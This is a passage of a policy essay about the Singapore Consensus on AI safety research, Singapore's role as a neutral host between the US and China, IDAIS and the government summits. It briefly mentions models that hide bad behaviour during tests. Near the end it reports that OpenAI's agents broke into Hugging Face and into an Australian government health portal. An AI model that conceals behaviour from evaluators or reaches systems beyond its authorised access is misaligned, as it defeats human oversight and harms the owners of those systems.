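One web search found no published criticism of the Consensus. This is weak evidence of agreement, because few people outside the process may have studied it closely. The strongest objections come from people discussing AI governance in general, and several apply directly to the Consensus.

The Consensus doesn't require anyone to do anything. A company can send an employee and appear in the list of contributors without changing anything it does. The text comes with no funding, and because it doesn't rank its priorities, it is harder to accuse a funder of ignoring it. In New Delhi, Donahoe complained that existing methods of managing AI risk were often "insufficiently binding" on developers, investors and regulators. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said that even good standards and laws are strong only on paper if no agency can enforce them. The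 Consensus is weaker still by this measure, since it isn't a standard.

The organisers present the Singapore Consensus as a basis for discussion and international research, and as a "living document" open to further views. They say they never meant it to be a set of commitments. If IMDA had asked for commitments, many contributors would have needed their employers' permission to take part, and the list of contributors would have been shorter.

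The 2026 companion report on AI agents is a partial response. Its ten principles are more practical than a list of research topics, and include giving an agent only the access it needs, giving it an identity that others can trace, and making sure that people can interrupt it. A hospital buying an AI agent could ask the supplier how it meets each one. The principles are voluntary, but the hospital can refuse to buy, which puts more pressure on the supplier than a research agenda can.

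### Is research the bottleneck?

A second objection is that the Consensus excludes policy, which matters most. On this view, if companies already know how to prevent a harm and don't bother, they need policy to make them act, and more research won't help. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, takes a strong version of this view. He told Donahoe's panel that the main danger was the "cut-throat race" between the leading laboratories, and he called for a slowdown. He also doubted that investors could do much, since the laboratories could easily replace their money. In October 2025 his institute had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

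Tallinn nevertheless contributed to the 2026 edition. The two positions are compatible because the proposed ban could end only if scientists learned how to control such systems, and the agenda lists much of what they would have to learn. Stuart Russell, who helped to draft both editions, made the same distinction in New Delhi, saying that building safe systems was partly a technical challenge and that making sure nobody builds unsafe ones was a challenge for governance.

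In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues accept much of this objection, acknowledging that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They want standards and policy frameworks to close the gap between the best available practice and what developers do. But they still leave out policy research, so the agenda does not try to close that gap itself.

How damaging this is depends on the kind of incident. Suppose existing methods could stop 70 of every 100 incidents of some type, but developers use them only half the time, so they stop 35. If developers always used them, they would stop another 35. Research that raised the 70 to 80 would stop only 5 more if developers still used the methods half the time. For a harder problem, such as models that hide bad behaviour during tests, suppose existing methods could stop only 10 in 100. Full adoption would stop just 5 more, while research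 that raised the 10 to 60 would stop 25 more, even with adoption at half.

The numbers are invented, but abusive images probably resemble the first case and loss of control the second. The critics are therefore right about much of the harm that AI does now, while the Consensus is easier to defend on the dangers that its contributors expect from more capable systems. Research also does more good when developers adopt what it produces. In the second case, full adoption would double the benefit of the same research.

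### Did a government host tilt the text towards innovation?

Both editions open with the aim of a trusted AI ecosystem that lets people "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". The 2026 edition adds that a few high-profile incidents could cause enough unease to keep everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits. A critic could reply that a backlash is sometimes justified, and that both editions treat public opposition as a hazard to manage. Singapore also wants to be an AI hub, and Teo told the May 2026 meeting that safety was "a vital aspect of our value proposition". The government therefore benefits when experts conclude that research can make AI trustworthy, and it would gain much less if they concluded that nobody should build certain systems.

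Teo says the conflict is often false, because a trusted place may attract more business than one that is merely fast. She also accepts that some rules must be compulsory. In New Delhi she compared AI to an IKEA sofa that the company has tested by having something jump on it 25,000 times. She said nobody expects the buyer to do that, and governments have to decide where to make such testing mandatory. She pointed to a new Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful images once notified. She worried that badly targeted rules would give citizens a "false promise" of protection.

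The list of topics includes making systems less autonomous and less general, which companies have commercial reasons to resist, so it doesn't look like the work of people protecting an industry. A tilt towards industry is easier to see in the organisers' decision to exclude policy. Contributors therefore didn't have to discuss whether to slow or stop AI development, the question that Tallinn considers most important. The exclusion also made it easier for American and Chinese participants to agree, so Singapore's commercial interests alone don't explain it.

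## What a neutral host can and cannot do

Max Tegmark thought the choice of host had a lot to do with the result. He told Will Knight of Wired that Singapore gets on well with both East and West, and that its leaders know they will not build artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves, so they want the countries that might build it to talk to each other. If he is right, both sides can accept Singapore as host, and Singapore has its own reason to want the talks to work.

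Josephine Teo has described Singapore's position in similar terms, telling the April 2025 meeting that it may not produce the most advanced chips or models and adding in 2026 that it may never control the frontier of AI. Singapore had also worked with the United States on aligning their approaches to AI governance and discussed AI safety with China in their Digital Policy Dialogue. Singapore does benefit from a reputation for safety, but that benefit does not depend on which of the two countries leads in AI.

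In the statement that Davies quoted, Xue Lan welcomed the synthesis as a promising sign "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation". In The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025), Tegmark said "The Americans and the Chinese agree" and described the mood as the opposite of Paris. Xue praised the result but did not credit the host, so the case for Singapore's special role depends mainly on Tegmark.

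### Two other routes

Chinese and Western scientists were already meeting without Singapore's help. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four more followed, the latest in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by the American think tank IAPS, describes meetings of this type as focused on catastrophic risks and attended by people from at least American and Chinese institutions.

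Governments had their own series of summits, which started at Bletchley Park in 2023.

| | Singapore meetings | IDAIS | Government summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Singapore, twice | Near Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi |
| Who attends | Scientists, company staff and officials | Mostly senior scientists | Government delegations, with companies and experts |
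| Who controls the draft | An expert committee and host officials | The participants | The host government, in talks with other governments |
| Result | A research agenda without signatures | Short signed statements | Declarations that states sign or refuse |
| Who organises the next one | The same government agency | A non-profit, the Safe AI Forum | Another government |

### Getting people to attend

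A venue matters first because people have to be able to get there. Since February 2024, Chinese citizens have been able to visit Singapore for up to 30 days without a visa, and Americans don't need one either. Chinese scientists need a visa for Britain, France or the United States, and Americans usually need one for China.

Visa-free entry makes more difference to a meeting of over 100 people that includes engineers and doctoral students than it does to IDAIS. IDAIS participants are eminent people who can plan months ahead and whose universities will help with the paperwork. Visa requirements have not stopped IDAIS from bringing Chinese scientists to England and Italy and Western ones to Beijing and Shanghai.

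Attending can also be politically risky. At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion of AI risk on Capitol Hill with Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. The two Chinese academics appeared on a screen, according to China-US Focus, a commentary site. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, reported that Washington was debating whether anyone could discuss AI safety with China separately from the contest over technological leadership. An American engineer can more easily justify a trip to a safety meeting in Singapore than one to Beijing, which they may have to defend to people who think the two issues can't be separated.

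If this is right, a neutral venue should help company staff most, because their employers have government contracts and export licences to protect. The lists of participants fit this prediction. None of the 19 people who signed the first IDAIS statement gave a developer of leading AI models as their current employer. Singapore attracted 11 people from American developers in 2025, and four Chinese companies joined in 2026. One of them, Huawei, has been under American export restrictions since 2019 and now appears on the same list of contributors as OpenAI.

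The venue cannot explain the whole difference. IDAIS chose eminent scientists and asked them to sign demands on AI companies, which few employees of those companies could do. Singapore asked contributors to comment on a research agenda.

The venue did less to attract governments. No American federal agency took part in 2025, although Singapore is on good terms with Washington. China doesn't seem to need neutral ground. It signed declarations at Bletchley and Paris, and its AI safety association, CnAISDA, exists mainly to represent the country in international AI discussions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads this as a sign that China will engage on frontier AI outside the United Nations, the venue it has traditionally preferred.

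### The draft and the next meeting

IDAIS participants write and sign the statement themselves. In London this took three days, and the statement called on states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. At a summit, the host proposes a text and other governments negotiate it, so a government that dislikes the result can only refuse to sign, as the United States did in Paris.

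Singapore government officials were among the writing coordinators. Participants from rival countries can accept this if they trust the host not to slip in the other side's wording. Leaving policy out of the text also helped. But Celine Yang argues in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* that culture and politics shape what people mean by "safety" and "risk", which makes safety hard to separate from politics. Chinese rules, for example, require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". An American and a Chinese scientist can agree on how to measure whether a model reliably refuses certain requests and still disagree about which requests it should refuse.

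Yang concludes that Singapore also needs to seek agreement on ethical principles. This is probably unnecessary for the dangers that take up most of the Consensus, since neither government wants a chatbot to help terrorists make a virus. Her objection is stronger for topics such as misinformation, where one government may want to suppress speech that the other protects.

Finally, a host can offer another meeting. Each summit has a new host, who can change the subject. In MDDI's *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI* (2025), Teo called the Paris meeting the third edition of what began as the AI Safety Summit, though France had by then dropped "safety" from the name. IDAIS depends less on governments. The Safe AI Forum, which runs it, became independent of FAR.AI in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme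 AI risks*. The forum has kept up roughly two dialogues every 18 months, but as a non-profit it has to keep finding money and partners.

Singapore has a stable government and an agency whose staff can plan ahead. The 2025 meeting took place a week before a general election. The party that had governed since 1959 won, and Teo was still the minister when the second meeting opened.

A neutral city is not enough to keep a process going. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then did not announce a second round for more than two years. Switzerland was neutral, but the talks could resume only if both governments wanted them to, and no one else was responsible for arranging another meeting.

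### Did the venue cause the agreement?

The venue does not seem to have caused the agreement, because some of the same people had already agreed elsewhere. Five of the eight members of the 2025 planning committee (Bengio, Russell, Song, Tegmark and Ya-Qin Zhang) had signed the Ditchley Park statement 18 months earlier, as had Yi Zeng and Adam Gleave, who both contributed to the Consensus. The statement's text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

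The Ditchley statement is also far more demanding than the Consensus. Its signatories wanted governments to register all models above a capability threshold and to set red lines, with immediate shutdown for any system that crossed them. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They signed the statement in Britain, a close American ally. The next dialogue was in China, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a partner, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

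Governments had also reached agreement without a neutral host. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. By the time of the Paris summit, the United States had a new administration with different views on regulation, which explains its refusal to sign there better than the move from England to France does.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear weapons, and says the conferences influenced several arms control treaties. Soviet scientists attended the first one in 1957, even though it was held in Canada, a NATO member. The comparison is somewhat generous to IDAIS. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, was a partner in the Venice dialogue, and the governments that signed those treaties had strong reasons of their own to do so, especially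 after the Cuban missile crisis.

So most of the planners already agreed before they came to Singapore, and the organisers left out the questions on which others would have disagreed. The machine-learning conference held there that week is another rival explanation for the turnout. Teo told participants that it had made sense to organise a Singapore AI Research Week because the conference was coming, and thanked many of them for taking part.

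The second meeting helps separate the effect of the host from the effect of ICLR. ICLR met in Brazil in 2026, so researchers had to travel to Singapore specially, yet turnout held up and the Chinese companies missing from the first meeting joined. The first meeting's reputation or growing worry about AI incidents may also have drawn people. The host probably influenced who took part much more than what they agreed on.

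Tegmark told AFP, in a report carried by The Star, that research can create political will. He gave the example of nuclear winter, which Reagan and Gorbachev took seriously though neither had seen one. If he is right, it matters that people from OpenAI and Alibaba have worked on the same list of research problems. But IDAIS has a stronger claim to have influenced governments so far. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy. Zhang is a founder of IDAIS, so he is not impartial, and he does not name a policy.

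### Between two blocs

Staying acceptable to both sides is becoming harder because each now has its own group of partner countries. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Singapore sent a senior official to its first summit, in Washington on 12 December 2025, and the wording of MDDI (2025) indicates that Singapore signed its non-binding declaration. When an MP asked what Singapore was contributing, the ministry's reply, MDDI (2026), emphasised mutual benefit and opportunities in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure.

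China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that by August 2026 Pax Silica had 24 signatories and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish WAICO. They also summarise a discussion among experts and officials, who noted that no Western country had joined WAICO and doubted that it involved clear commitments. Several also doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer, and some feared that the two together would deepen a "bipolar framing" of AI governance.

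In September 2026 Teo told Parliament that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements with China. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has no common position on either body, so Singapore cannot defer to a regional one. In the same reply (MDDI, 2026), Teo called one-to-one comparisons between initiatives "less meaningful" than Singapore's overall relationship with each partner. She listed a cyber dialogue with the United States, a digital policy dialogue with China, and a UN-backed AI commission with members from both countries.

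For now, Singapore has signed the American Pax Silica declaration and is still considering whether to join the Chinese body, WAICO. Other governments will compare these choices, even though Pax Silica is a supply-chain initiative and WAICO is a cooperation body. Signing the declaration does not seem to have put off Chinese companies, which contributed to the Consensus five months later. Nobody knows whether American companies would be put off if Singapore joined WAICO.

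### The September 2026 declaration

Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the declaration on frontier AI on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Its first supporters were 20 countries and the European Union. Singapore was the only one from East, South or Southeast Asia. The Straits Times called it the only Asian country among them, but the newspaper's list also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

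The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked UN member states to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and convene governments when AI systems crossed capability thresholds. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, but they did not call for a slowdown.

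The United States and China both stayed out, so Singapore did not side with one against the other by signing. But it did take a side on regulation, because its prime minister endorsed answers to questions that the organisers of the 2025 meeting had kept off the agenda. The United States prefers voluntary arrangements. Tanner and colleagues note that a US executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

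The companies may mind less. Nine days before the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to CNA. A host can also keep its diplomacy separate from its conferences, as long as attending scientists don't find the government's policy written into the next draft.

Singapore's ministers do not seem to have settled how much international AI governance they want. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN later in September that countries needed common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). A month later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong argued against elaborate new architecture and for small groups building practical tools. The two positions are compatible if the institution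 is created last, but a country that campaigns for a particular institution is doing more than hosting.

### When the rivals talk to each other

On 20 September, the day before the declaration, senior American and Chinese officials met and promised further talks on AI safety. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government preferred the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides had not needed a third country to bring them together, and they planned another exchange by November.

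By Tegmark's reasoning, the dialogue between the two governments is good news for Singapore, which has an interest in the talks happening, wherever they are held. But nothing suggests that the Singapore meetings led to it. The summer's incidents, especially the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, gave both governments enough reason to talk.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues that the main obstacle to progress is political. Experts have already discussed many of the technical questions at IDAIS and in other unofficial dialogues, but CISS says officials need a minimum of trust, which means no new sanctions or technology restrictions just before the talks. That condition is close to the Chinese government's position. CISS also has a stake in unofficial dialogue because it ran four rounds with European experts in 2024 and 2025 (*Summary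 and Key Outcomes*, 2026).

If CISS is right, another list of research problems from a neutral venue will not help the two governments much. CISS suggests that the governments agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable AI cyber activities. Diplomats can write such a list without new science, but to find out whether the other side is keeping to it, they would need ways to trace AI agents and test what models can do. The Singapore Consensus treats much of this as unsolved.

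Unofficial meetings can also cover subjects that officials avoid. A commentary in China-US Focus on the earlier official talks argued that expert dialogues could push the governments to hold deeper talks, partly by involving scientists and companies. Singapore is well placed to host such meetings because its participant list already includes companies from both countries, which neither IDAIS nor the official dialogue can easily match.

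A channel between Washington and Beijing does little for other countries. In September, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a government health portal in Australia, which neither builds leading models nor has a seat in the new dialogue. If a similar agent threatened Singapore's hospitals, the Singaporean government would depend on one of the two powers, or on a company, to pass on a warning. The reporting pilot that Wong proposed in October is meant to address this problem. Good relations with Washington and Beijing would not be enough for Singapore to run it, because many smaller countries would also have to trust Singapore with reports of their own failures.
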